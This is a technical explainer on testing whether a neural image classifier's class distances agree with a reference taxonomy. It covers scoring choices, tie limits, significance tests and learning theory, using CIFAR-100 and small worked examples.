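# Testing whether a classifier's learned class distances match a known taxonomy

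## What the test asks and where it comes from

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Although such a network is trained only to name the right class, it also comes to place some classes closer together than others in an internal space of many dimensions. People have already arranged many of the same classes by kind, in biological classifications and dictionaries of concepts, so researchers can compare the two arrangements. Kim, Parviainen and colleagues (2023) illustrated the comparison in *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* by asking whether a model that names species places a dog closer to a cat than to a rose.

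If the model places "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "rose", that would mean its internal order agrees with biology on this point without having been explicitly trained to, since the label "dog" doesn't indicate that dogs are more closely related to cats than to roses. A single result like this is weak evidence, because a network that placed its classes at random would also put the dog nearer to the cat half the time. The comparison becomes informative when it covers dozens or hundreds of classes. Kim and colleagues suggested that the outcome could then help people judge whether a model is trustworthy, though that is much harder to establish than the agreement itself.

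### How a class comes to have a position

A neural network classifier works in two stages. In the first, which takes up nearly all of the network, it turns the picture into a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space. This vector is the picture's embedding; in the experiments of Kim and colleagues it has 128 numbers. In the second stage the network compares the embedding with one stored vector of weights for each class. The score of class *y* for picture *x* is

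score(*y*) = *W_y* · *f*(*x*) + *b_y*,

where *f*(*x*) is the embedding, *W_y* the weight vector of the class and *b_y* a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. In some designs the network rescales every vector to length one and drops the constant, and then the winner is simply the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the embedding. If two classes have the weight vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), a picture with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) goes to the class at (0, 1).

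Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives "dog" 70 per cent for a picture of a dog, the penalty is the same whether the other 30 per cent goes to "cat" or to "rose". This training therefore never directly rewards the network for placing related classes close together. If they do end up close together, the cause must be the pictures, the design of the network, or earlier training on other pictures.

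To measure the distance between two classes, researchers need a single vector for each class, called its class representative. Two common choices are the prototype, which is the average of the embeddings of the class's examples, and the proxy, which is the classifier's weight vector for the class. The two can differ. For example, if an experimenter fixes the proxies before training, the prototypes will still move as the network learns.

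The other side of the comparison is the reference taxonomy, a tree of classes that somebody has drawn up before the test. Kim and colleagues used one for CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes. A few of its branches look like this:

```
all classes
├── animals
│   ├── mammals
│   │   ├── large carnivores: lion, tiger, wolf
│   │   ├── medium-sized mammals: fox
│   │   └── people: woman
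│   └── non-mammal vertebrates
│       └── fish: shark
├── artificial
│   └── artificial (indoor)
│       └── household electrical devices: lamp
└── nature (non-animal)
    └── plants
        ├── flowers: rose
        └── trees: oak
```

The taxonomic distance between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. The distance from "tiger" to "woman" is 4, because the path goes two steps up to "mammals" and two steps down. "Mammals" is their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both. The distance from "tiger" to "shark" is 6, and the distance from "tiger" to "rose" is 8. CIFAR-100 has no dogs or cats, but a wolf and a lion can stand in for them. "Wolf" and "lion" are 2 steps apart, and each is 8 steps from "rose".

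A reference taxonomy reflects the choices of whoever built it. In these same branches, the wolf is closer to the lion than to the fox because the tree sorts mammals partly by size and diet. A zoologist would put the wolf and the fox together in the dog family. Doing the same would lower a model's score against this tree and raise it against a biological one.

The model and the tree each give a class-distance matrix, a table of the distances between every pair of classes. For 100 classes, there are 4,950 pairs. The test compares the two tables, and there are several ways to score how well they agree.

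### The 2023 proposal and its motive

Kim and colleagues worked at the Institute of Marine Research and the University of Bergen in Norway, and three of their five datasets consist of plankton images. Part of their interest in class distances comes from these datasets, which include classes that no biological taxonomy covers, such as "large bubbles" and "dark debris", and class names that are missing from WordNet, the database of English words that supplies many reference taxonomies. The distances between class representatives can provide a rough taxonomy where none exists, or be compared with an existing one to check the model. More broadly, Kim and colleagues suggest that such inspections "can be used to evaluate the trustworthiness of a model".

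That sentence appears in the introduction, and Kim and colleagues do not return to it or define trustworthiness. In their experiments, they vary how the classifier learns and measure accuracy, agreement with the taxonomy, and how far predictions lie from the right class. The suggestion that a model with better agreement deserves more trust is plausible, but they do not test it.

The motive for the test is that some errors are worse than others, while ordinary accuracy counts every wrong answer alike. Kim and colleagues point out that if a driverless car's vision system mistakes a person for a tree, the result can be far worse than if it mistakes a streetlight for a tree. They adapted the example from *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019). Deng, Berg and colleagues had made a similar point in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010),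 suggesting that calling a dog a cat should perhaps count as a less serious error than calling it a microwave.

A taxonomy can be used to measure how serious a classifier's mistake is. Mistake severity is the distance in the taxonomy between the predicted class and the correct one, which Bertinetto and colleagues measure by the height of the two classes' lowest common ancestor. They found that well-known networks had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed. They also explain why the field had lost interest in mistake severity: the organisers of ImageNet, then the main image classification competition, had once scored entries by a hierarchical measure as well, but dropped it because it ranked them in the same order as plain error rates did.

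The driving example, however, fits the taxonomies badly. In the CIFAR-100 taxonomy, a woman and a lamp are both 8 steps from an oak, so mistaking either for an oak counts as equally severe. WordNet is even less suitable because it groups people and trees under living things, which places a person closer to a tree than a lamppost is. Matching either taxonomy perfectly would therefore not protect a model against mistaking a person for a tree, the error that motivates the argument. Engineers could build a taxonomy based on danger instead, but they would then be testing the model against their own safety priorities rather than established knowledge about the classes. Taxonomic distance is a better measure of how absurd an error is than of how much harm it does.

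### Earlier strands

The idea that a classifier contains a hierarchy of classes is older than the 2023 paper. It came from studying errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives pictures of one class the label of another. Godbole, Sarawagi and Chakrabarti (2002) used one to save computing time in *Scaling multi-class support vector machines using inter-class confusion*, and Kim and colleagues credit a report by Godbole from the same year with deriving topic hierarchies from such tables. Griffin and Perona (2008) also wanted to save time in *Learning and Using Taxonomies For Fast Visual Categorization*. Their algorithm repeatedly split the classes into the two groups that the classifier confused least, which produced a sensible taxonomy of the Caltech-256 image set as a by-product.

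Deng and colleagues then looked at 7,404 classes. When they put the rows and columns of the error table in WordNet order, the errors gathered in blocks along the diagonal, and the two largest blocks corresponded roughly to animals and artifacts. The fit was far from exact, with a good deal of noise and a faint plaid pattern across the table. Their classifiers were not neural networks, so the block pattern is not specific to deep learning. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found a similar pattern in neural networks that had learned the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition without any information about the hierarchy. Two blocks, natural objects and artifacts, held more than 98 per cent of the errors. If the errors had fallen at random, only about half would have been within two blocks of similar size.

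A class with only a few examples leaves its row of a confusion matrix almost empty, which Kim and colleagues give as a reason to look at class representatives instead. Some of their plankton classes have only one or two images. Even the rarest class has a representative, though one built from a single image is hardly reliable either.

A second line of work compared a network's internal activations with the taxonomy. In *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016) ran 20,000 ImageNet pictures through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, and averaged its internal activations for each of 1,000 classes. They ranked the classes by their distance from each class in turn, ranked them again by distance in WordNet, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was between 0.44 and 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is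 none), depending on how they measured distance in WordNet. The 118 kinds of dog, from chihuahuas to Great Danes, formed a cluster, and a visible gap separated living things from everything else, with a few exceptions such as the lobster and the baseball player. This is nearly the test that Kim and colleagues later proposed, except that the vectors drew on layers throughout the network, with over a million values each, and not only on the embedding used for classification. With the top layers alone, the average correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.46 for all layers.

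Work on traffic signs linked the test to safety. In *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) described each of 43 German signs by hand, recording its shape, colour, pictogram, number and whether it was crossed out. They then fitted a linear map from the network's last hidden layer to these attributes. For each new picture, they could use the map to estimate the sign's attributes and measure how far these were from the description of the sign the network predicted. In one case, the classifier misclassified an "end of no overtaking" sign as "no overtaking". The estimated attributes were round, red, crossed out, with cars and no number. No sign in the list has that combination, so the system could discard the prediction. The red probably came from colour fringing in the photograph.

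This distance detected errors almost as well as the best method in the comparison, which runs the network 100 times per picture. The classifier was 99.27 per cent accurate, so the result is based on roughly 100 errors. It is evidence that a clash with prior knowledge can expose a mistake, but the prior knowledge was a list of attributes rather than a tree, and the method judges one prediction at a time. The result doesn't show whether a single score for a whole model helps predict that model's future errors.

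### What "trustworthy" covers

Since the 2023 paper leaves the word undefined, an official definition helps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and one chapter of it, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability: it does the job it is meant for, and does so consistently
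- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps
- accountability and transparency: outsiders can learn how it was built and used, and who answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: users can find out how it reaches its outputs and what these mean
- privacy: it guards people's personal data
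- fairness: its makers and operators keep harmful bias in check

NIST's framework treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A robust system, which NIST discusses under the same heading, maintains its performance when circumstances vary. NIST adds that measurements should account for the greater harm that some failures cause. The example of the person and the tree illustrates this. NIST also warns that working on one characteristic at a time will not make a system trustworthy. It is now revising this version of the framework.

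Comparing class distances cannot assess most of the properties on the list. A model can place dogs close to cats and still leak private data or be vulnerable to attackers. At best, the comparison is relevant to reliability, robustness and interpretability, and to safety to the extent that milder errors are safer.

Even within those limits, the proposal makes three claims that need different evidence. The claim that the distances match concerns one model and one taxonomy, and two tables of distances and a baseline are enough to check it.

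A stronger claim is that the match explains the model's behaviour. There is some reason to expect this in a classifier that picks the nearest proxy, since a blurred picture of a dog is likely to be mistaken for a neighbouring class first. There is less reason to expect it for averages over layers that do not feed the decision directly. To establish the claim, researchers would have to show that the model confuses close classes more often than distant ones, and preferably that changing the distances changes the errors.

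The claim that the match predicts reliability is a claim about differences across many models. For it to hold, models that agree better with the taxonomy would have to make fewer or milder errors, or perform better on unfamiliar pictures. The agreement score would also have to provide information that ordinary test accuracy does not, which the hierarchical measure in the ImageNet competition failed to do. A match doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable at all. Kim and colleagues found that even a network with random weights, which hasn't learned to name anything, agreed with the taxonomy better than chance.

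## Scoring the agreement between two sets of distances

To compare random networks with the taxonomy, Kim and colleagues needed a score for how well two sets of distances agree. Computing this score involves several choices, some of which change it considerably.

### The model's distances

The first choice is between prototypes and proxies. Kim and colleagues make a class's prototype by rescaling the embedding of each of its training pictures to length one, averaging them, and rescaling the average to length one. Prototypes show where the network puts its pictures, and proxies are the points it compares them with. The two can differ, so it is sensible to report both, as Kim and colleagues do.

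The next choice is how to measure distance. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it ignores their lengths. For vectors *u* and *v* of length one, separated by an angle θ,

‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so the pair with the smaller angle also has the smaller straight-line distance. Any score that uses only the order of the distances then comes out the same either way.

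Cosine distance and straight-line distance can rank classes differently when their vectors differ in length. Suppose a network puts the dog at (1, 0), the cat at (3, 0) and the rose at (1, 1). The cat is nearer to the dog by cosine distance, at 0 against 0.29 for the rose, but the rose is nearer by straight-line distance, at 1 against 2 for the cat. An ordinary classifier doesn't fix the lengths of its vectors, so whether the cat or the rose is nearer to the dog may depend on which distance is chosen.

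### The tree's distances

There are three common ways to measure taxonomic distance:

- **Path length** is the number of steps along the tree, the measure that Kim and colleagues use.
- **The height of the lowest common ancestor** is the number of steps from that category down to the deepest class below it. Dividing by the height of the whole tree gives a number between 0 and 1.
- **Information content** measures how specific a category is. The usual definition is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a randomly drawn class belongs to the category.

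Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, turn information content into a distance by subtraction. They take the information content of the correct class and subtract that of the lowest common ancestor it shares with the predicted class. If all classes are equally likely, the result is simply the logarithm of the number of classes under the common ancestor. In the CIFAR-100 tree, with logarithms to base 2, the three measures give:

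| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Path length | Height | Information distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion, tiger | large carnivores (5 classes) | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| bee, crab | invertebrates (10) | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| tiger, woman | mammals (30) | 4 | 2 | 4.9 |
| tiger, shark | animals (50) | 6 | 3 | 5.6 |
| tiger, rose | all classes (100) | 8 | 4 | 6.6 |

The bee and the crab are as far apart as the tiger and the woman when distance is measured by path length or height. They are closer than the tiger and the woman when it is measured by information content, because "invertebrates" covers fewer classes in CIFAR-100 than "mammals". Those class counts reflect which animals the dataset's makers happened to include, since invertebrate species far outnumber mammal species in nature.

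The choice of taxonomic distance matters less if we look only at distances from one class. The possible common ancestors of a tiger and any other class form a single chain, from "large carnivores" up to "all classes". Height and information distance both increase at every step up this chain, so they always rank the other classes in the same order. Path length also gives that order if all classes are equally deep in the taxonomy, as they are in CIFAR-100.

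In an uneven tree, path length can place a class closer to a distant relative than to a near one. Suppose dog and horse are each four steps below "mammals", where their branches meet, and trout is two steps below "animals", the category just above "mammals". The dog is then 8 steps from the horse but only 7 from the trout. WordNet is uneven in this way, so height or information content is the safer choice for it.

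### The same comparison in neuroscience

The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, developed a general method for comparing such tables. They wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity, but it is hard to say which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron or spot in a brain scan, so they compared distances instead of activities. The experimenter measures how much the brain's response to each picture differs from its response to every other picture, does the same for the model, and checks whether the two tables agree. This requires only that both tables cover the same items. In the taxonomy test, the network takes the place of the brain, and the tree takes the place of the model meant to explain the brain.

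Much of the advice from neuroscience applies here. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends comparing only the order of the distances, because a model rarely predicts their exact sizes. This suits a taxonomy even better, since there is no reason to expect classes four steps apart to be exactly twice as far apart in the embedding as classes two steps apart.

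Another lesson concerns noise. A prototype made from a few pictures will miss the true centre of its class, and such misses tend to make distances look longer. Before any rescaling, the expected squared distance between the averages of classes *a* and *b* is

true squared distance + σ_a²/*n_a* + σ_b²/*n_b*,

where *n* is the number of pictures in a class and σ² measures how widely they scatter. In one of the plankton datasets of Kim and colleagues, the classes have between 1 and 456 images. The rare classes will therefore tend to look too remote from all the others, whatever their biology. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes a remedy. The experimenter splits the data into independent halves, computes the difference between two classes in each half, and takes the inner product of the two differences, so that the noise cancels on average. Kim and colleagues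 use the plain distances, and the remedy could not help a class with a single image anyway.

### Testing one triplet

The smallest comparison is a triplet test, which involves three classes. In *Understanding Class Representations*, a study of sorting texts by topic, Hoppe, Dessì and Sack (2021) compare an anchor class with two others, A and B, where A should be closer to the anchor. The model passes if the cosine similarity between the anchor and A is higher than between the anchor and B. For example, if the anchor is dog, cat should be closer to it than rose.

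A model unrelated to the taxonomy passes a triplet half the time, so one pass can at most double the odds that a model follows the taxonomy rather than ignoring it. The obvious improvement is to run every triplet. With 100 classes there are 485,100 triplets, but in the CIFAR-100 tree 48 per cent of them have no right answer because A and B are equally far from the anchor.

People also find many triplets undecidable. Hoppe and colleagues asked 11 computer scientists to judge 3,000 random triplets drawn from 31 research fields, with five votes on each. Agreement between judges was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and judges who saw the same triplets twice agreed with themselves at an average of 0.49. The researchers then kept only the 1,266 triplets with at most one dissenting vote, and for 612 of these the judges had decided that no decision was possible. Animals and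 plants are probably easier to judge than research fields, but a taxonomy still gives definite answers to some questions on which informed people would disagree, and a model that differs from the taxonomy on those questions has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Scoring a row, then the whole table

A row of the class-distance matrix holds all the distances from one class. Consider a small tree with five classes, each three steps below the root. Dog and cat are mammals, trout is a fish, and rose and oak are plants from different groups. Suppose a model orders the other classes by distance from the dog as cat, rose, oak, trout. Rose and oak are equally far from the dog on the tree, so they share the average of ranks 3 and 4:

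| Class | Steps from dog | Rank on the tree | Rank in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| trout | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| rose | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |
| oak | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. It is 1 if the ranks are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Subtracting the mean rank of 2.5 gives −1.5, −0.5, 1 and 1 for the tree, and −1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for the model. The products of these add up to 1.5, and the squares add up to 4.5 and 5. The correlation is therefore

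1.5 / √(4.5 × 5) = 0.32.

This model passes the dog-cat-rose test, but it places a dog closer to an oak than to a fish. It passes only three of the five triplets anchored on the dog that have an answer. A score of 0.32 isn't much better than luck either, because 8 of the 24 possible orders of four classes score at least as high. Even the best possible score comes up by chance one time in 12.

The mean correlation of Kim and colleagues combines the rows. They compute Spearman's correlation *r* for each class and convert it with Fisher's transformation,

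*z* = arctanh(*r*) = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

Then they average the *z* values and convert the average back with tanh. The transformation stretches the scale near 1, so rows with high correlations count for more. Two rows that score 0.3 and 0.9 have a plain average of 0.60 but a Fisher average of 0.71. The row-by-row step has a precedent in a comparison of human and monkey brains, described in MRC CBU's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*. Researchers correlated the 91 distances from each picture to the others in one species with the corresponding 91 distances in the other.

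It is more common to correlate all pairs at once. The experimenter lists the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of each table, ranks each list, and correlates the ranks, as set out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). This also compares pairs that have no class in common. In the five-class tree, dog and cat are 2 steps apart, and rose and oak are 4. A model that placed all plants close together could put rose and oak closer than dog and cat and still have every row in perfect order. This error would lower the correlation over all pairs but not the mean of the row correlations.

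The taxonomy determines whether that should count against the model. Two steps among mammals may not represent the same amount of difference as two steps among plants, and when they don't, scoring by row is fairer.

### Ties limit the score

A model almost never puts two classes at exactly the same distance from a third, but a tree does so all the time. As a result, even a model that never contradicts the tree scores below 1. When *n* classes all have different ranks, the squared deviations of the ranks from their mean add up to (*n*³ − *n*)/12. Giving *t* tied classes their average rank reduces this sum by (*t*³ − *t*)/12. The highest possible Spearman correlation is therefore

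√(1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*)/(*n*³ − *n*)),

where the sum runs over the groups of tied classes. For the dog's row, *n* is 4 and there is one tie of two classes, so the limit is √(1 − 6/60) = 0.95.

Larger trees have more ties. From an insect class in the CIFAR-100 tree, 4 classes lie at 2 steps, 5 at 4 steps, 40 at 6 steps and 50 at 8 steps, which gives a limit of 0.90. Other branches have much lower limits:

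| Starting class | At 2 steps | At 4 | At 6 | At 8 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mammal | 4 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 0.92 |
| any other animal | 4 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.90 |
| an artificial object | 4 | 10 | 15 | 70 | 0.80 |
| a plant | 4 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 0.69 |
| a natural scene | 4 | 0 | 15 | 80 | 0.68 |

Combining all 100 rows by Fisher's method gives a limit of 0.853 for the mean correlation. The limit for the correlation over all pairs is 0.86.

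These limits explain one of Kim and colleagues' results. In some experiments they fixed the proxies before training, at positions computed to reproduce the distances on the tree. The mean correlation of these proxies on CIFAR-100 was 0.8580, slightly above the limit of 0.853. If each row also includes the distance from the class to itself, which is zero in both tables, the limit rises to 0.8580, the reported figure. So the proxies almost certainly matched the tree's order perfectly, despite the correlation being below 1, and the calculation almost certainly included the self-distances.

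The score should leave out self-distances, because every model gets them right. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the same advice for analyses that draw some items more than once. With 100 classes, including self-distances raises the expected score of an unrelated model only from 0 to about 0.04, but in the five-class example it would raise the dog's score from 0.32 to 0.67.

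Experimenters can correct for ties in two ways. They can divide by the limit, which turns the dog's 0.32 into 0.33, to show how close a model comes to the best possible score and make scores on different trees easier to compare. To decide which of several trees fits a model best, they need a different correction, because Spearman's correlation can favour coarse trees with many ties. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two crude models that only sorted items into categories scored significantly higher than the true model that generated the data. The true model came first when they used Kendall's tau-a, which subtracts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from the share of correctly ordered ones and counts ties as neither. For the dog's row, tau-a is the triplet test in another form and equals (3 − 2)/6 = 0.17.

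*Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends a faster alternative, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. For the dog's row, this average is 0.30.

Large groups of ties also allow a high mean correlation to come almost entirely from one very broad distinction. In CIFAR-100, a model that separates animals from everything else but arranges the classes within each half at random has an expected mean correlation of about 0.70, out of a possible 0.853. A model that correctly forms all twenty of the smallest groups, putting trout with shark and rose with tulip, but scatters those groups at random would score only about 0.14. Yet the second model arguably captures more about the classes, and it would make milder mistakes if it confused each class with its neighbours. To check whether a high score comes mainly from one broad distinction, researchers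 can score each level of the tree separately, or compare the model's groups directly with the tree's, as tree-based scores do.

### How much agreement chance produces

The usual significance test for a correlation is unsuitable here because it assumes independent data points, and the distances between classes depend on each other. The 4,950 distances in CIFAR-100 come from only 100 class representatives, and moving one representative changes 99 distances. Distances also constrain each other, since two classes that are both close to a third can't be far apart. If all 4,950 distances were independent, a correlation as low as 0.03 would be statistically significant. With only 100 representatives, a model whose distances are unrelated to the taxonomy could easily reach that by chance.

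A fairer test is to shuffle the class names on the tree. The experimenter leaves the model's table unchanged, assigns the 100 names to the ends of the branches at random, and computes the score again. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times gives the range of scores to expect when the names carry no information. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, for example, shuffled the labels of screen locations 1,000 times and accepted a match with brain activity if the real correlation exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

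Shuffling preserves everything about the two tables except the link between them. The model's distances still constrain each other, the tree has the same ties, and any increase in the score from self-distances also appears in the shuffled scores. The test needs enough classes to produce a small p-value. The five-class tree has 120 possible arrangements of names, but swapping dog with cat or rose with oak changes nothing, so only 30 are different and even a perfect match would have a p-value of 1/30. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at 7 items, and their software requires 20.

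Statisticians call this the Mantel test, after Nathan Mantel, who introduced it in 1967 to study clusters of disease. Critics, many of them ecologists and evolutionary biologists, object that it often misses real relationships that a test on the original measurements would detect. It can also produce false positives when the items are not independent. For instance, if one photographer took all the fish pictures in the same aquarium, the fish classes could end up close together because of the shared background. Shuffling would treat each fish class as separate evidence, even though their closeness has a single cause. An extension that tries to control for a third table of distances is especially prone to false positives.

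Another limitation is that the test checks only whether the model and the tree are completely unrelated, so the imaginary model that separates animals from everything else would pass easily. A stricter version shuffles names only within the animals and within the rest, to test whether the model agrees with the tree beyond that first division.

Shuffling also can't show that one model agrees with the tree better than another. As Nili and colleagues point out, it simulates a case where neither model is related to the tree, but the comparison requires a case where both are related to it equally well. Researchers can instead use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw new sets of classes at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and check how much the difference between the models' agreement with the tree varies. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* found the bootstrap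 accurate with 40 or more items and overcautious with fewer, in simulations based on a neural network.

Other simulations in the same paper, which used randomly generated data instead of a neural network, show what can happen when researchers ignore the choice of items. Tests that accounted only for differences between the people in an experiment found a difference between two equally good models up to 60 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues face a similar problem because they calculate their confidence intervals by training each model five times on the same classes. The intervals show how much the result varies between training runs, but not whether it would hold for other classes. Kim and colleagues partly make up for this by focusing on trends that appear in all five of their datasets.

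Finding some agreement doesn't establish much, even when the test is sound. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in brain activity "a very low bar" for a model, since many models will do so, and they recommend testing several models against each other. For a classifier, the taxonomy could be tested against a table of how similar the classes are in colour or in shape. The network's score should also be compared with that of the untrained baseline.

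## Theory: when a classifier's distances should follow a taxonomy

When a classifier develops a taxonomy on its own, it most likely does so because images of related classes have features in common. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this to happen early in training, and to expect long training to undo much of it. Two networks with identical outputs can also place their classes quite differently.

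### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns which properties things have. It receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce the item's properties, such as flying. The network has two layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them, which is simple enough for them to solve its whole course of learning exactly. Their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Here is a slightly fuller version of it:

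| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table has no entry for "animal", but a singular value decomposition can find the category. The decomposition splits the table into patterns, each with a value for each of the four items and a strength, called its singular value *s*. The pattern that contrasts animals with plants gives each animal ½ and each plant −½. Multiplying each row's entries by these values and adding the results gives 0 for "grows", 1 for "moves", −1 for "has roots", and ½ or −½ for the other four rows. The squares of these seven sums add up to 3, so *s* is √3, or about 1.73. The contrast between canary and salmon involves only flying and swimming, and its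 strength is 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties.

The strength of a pattern determines how fast the network learns it. If *a* is the strength the pattern has reached inside the network so far, then

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ,

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Growth is proportional to *a* itself because the signal passes through two layers that both start out weak. A strong pattern therefore pulls ahead early. From a small starting value ε, learning takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε). A network with one layer takes about τ ln(*s*/ε), which hardly depends on *s*. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

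| Pattern | Strength | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

So the order from broad to fine depends on the network having more than one layer, as well as on the data.

The distances between items follow from this, because an item's coordinate for each pattern in the middle layer is √*a* times its value in the pattern. At the end of training, the squared distance is 2 from canary to salmon and 2.73 from canary to oak. At time 2.7, when the network has learned most of the broad contrast and little of the fine ones, the squared distances are 0.36 and 1.69. The hierarchy is therefore much more pronounced partway through training than at the end.

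Saxe and colleagues extended the result to larger trees using artificial data in which properties pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally change along a branch. The singular values again decreased from broad distinctions to fine ones, but this order depends on the data. If closely related groups have opposite properties, not merely different ones, the finer distinction can be the stronger one. The network also learns properties that cut across the tree, such as sex.

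### From properties to labels

A classifier outputs a separate label for each class, and the labels have nothing in common. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are practically unrelated to each other, so all similarity comes from the properties the network must produce. If both the inputs and the labels are unrelated, all four singular values are equal and every class ends up equally far from every other. A classifier's distances can therefore follow a taxonomy only if the pictures of related classes share properties.

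The same algebra applies when the network receives the columns of the property table as inputs and learns to output the four labels, with squared error as the penalty and small starting weights. It still learns the broad patterns first, and its embeddings end up at the same squared distances as before, 2 for canary and salmon and 2.73 for canary and oak. The squared distances between proxies, however, are 2 for canary and salmon but only 1.58 for canary and oak. Because the canary's embedding resembles the salmon's, the canary's proxy has to point away from the salmon's embedding to separate the two.

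In this small model, prototypes pass the taxonomy test but proxies fail it. A real network can reshape its embeddings more freely and may not behave this way, but the example is another reason to report both.

### An exact place for every tree

A network can in principle match a taxonomy perfectly. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, give a simple construction in which each edge of the tree has its own axis. To place a class, follow the path from the root to that class. For each edge on the path, enter the square root of the edge's length on its axis, and enter 0 on all the others. With four items and six edges of length 1, this gives:

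- canary: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- salmon: (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- oak: (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- rose: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1)

These are the columns of the property table without "grows". The first axis could stand for "moves", the second for "has roots", and so on.

Subtracting one class's vector from another's cancels the edges that lie on both routes from the root, and edges on neither route are 0 in both vectors. Only the edges on the path between the two classes remain. Each contributes the square of √ℓ, which is its length ℓ, so the squared distance equals the path length. This is 2 for canary and salmon and 4 for canary and oak.

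Ordinary, unsquared distances cannot in general match the number of steps between points in a taxonomy, as *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) points out. Suppose a category has three classes, each one step below it. Any two of the classes are two steps apart, so the category would have to lie halfway between all three pairs at once, which is impossible. A rank correlation is the same for squared and unsquared distances, because squaring doesn't change their order.

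Layer and Rhodes also prove that *n* classes placed in this way occupy exactly *n* − 1 dimensions. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 need 99, so they would fit into the 128-dimensional embeddings of Kim and colleagues. The axes wouldn't have to be perfectly perpendicular, either. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* shows that random directions for the branches approximate this placement, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

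### More classes than dimensions

When there are many more classes than dimensions, the exact construction is impossible. The best least-squares approximation keeps the strongest patterns and drops the weakest, so fine distinctions are lost first. In one dimension, the canary and the salmon would share one point, and the oak and the rose would share another. Such a model could still get a high mean correlation, because the broadest distinction can account for most of the score.

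A classifier has to tell the canary and the salmon apart, though, so it can't put them at the same point. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied this conflict in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, using networks that rescale all embeddings and proxies to length one. They proved that, in a limiting case of the usual penalty, the best proxies maximize the smallest distance between any class and the region spanned by the others. The number of dimensions needed to keep classes a given distance apart grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a network can be accurate in far fewer dimensions than the tree would need.

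With too few dimensions for all classes to be equally far apart, some have to be neighbours. To see which ones, Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings on cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks. The best arrangement is a square, which allows three possibilities, depending on which class is diagonally opposite the cat. The cat and the dog were next to each other in all five training runs. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because two of the three arrangements put them side by side, and choosing at random would give the same result in all five runs about 13 per cent of the time.

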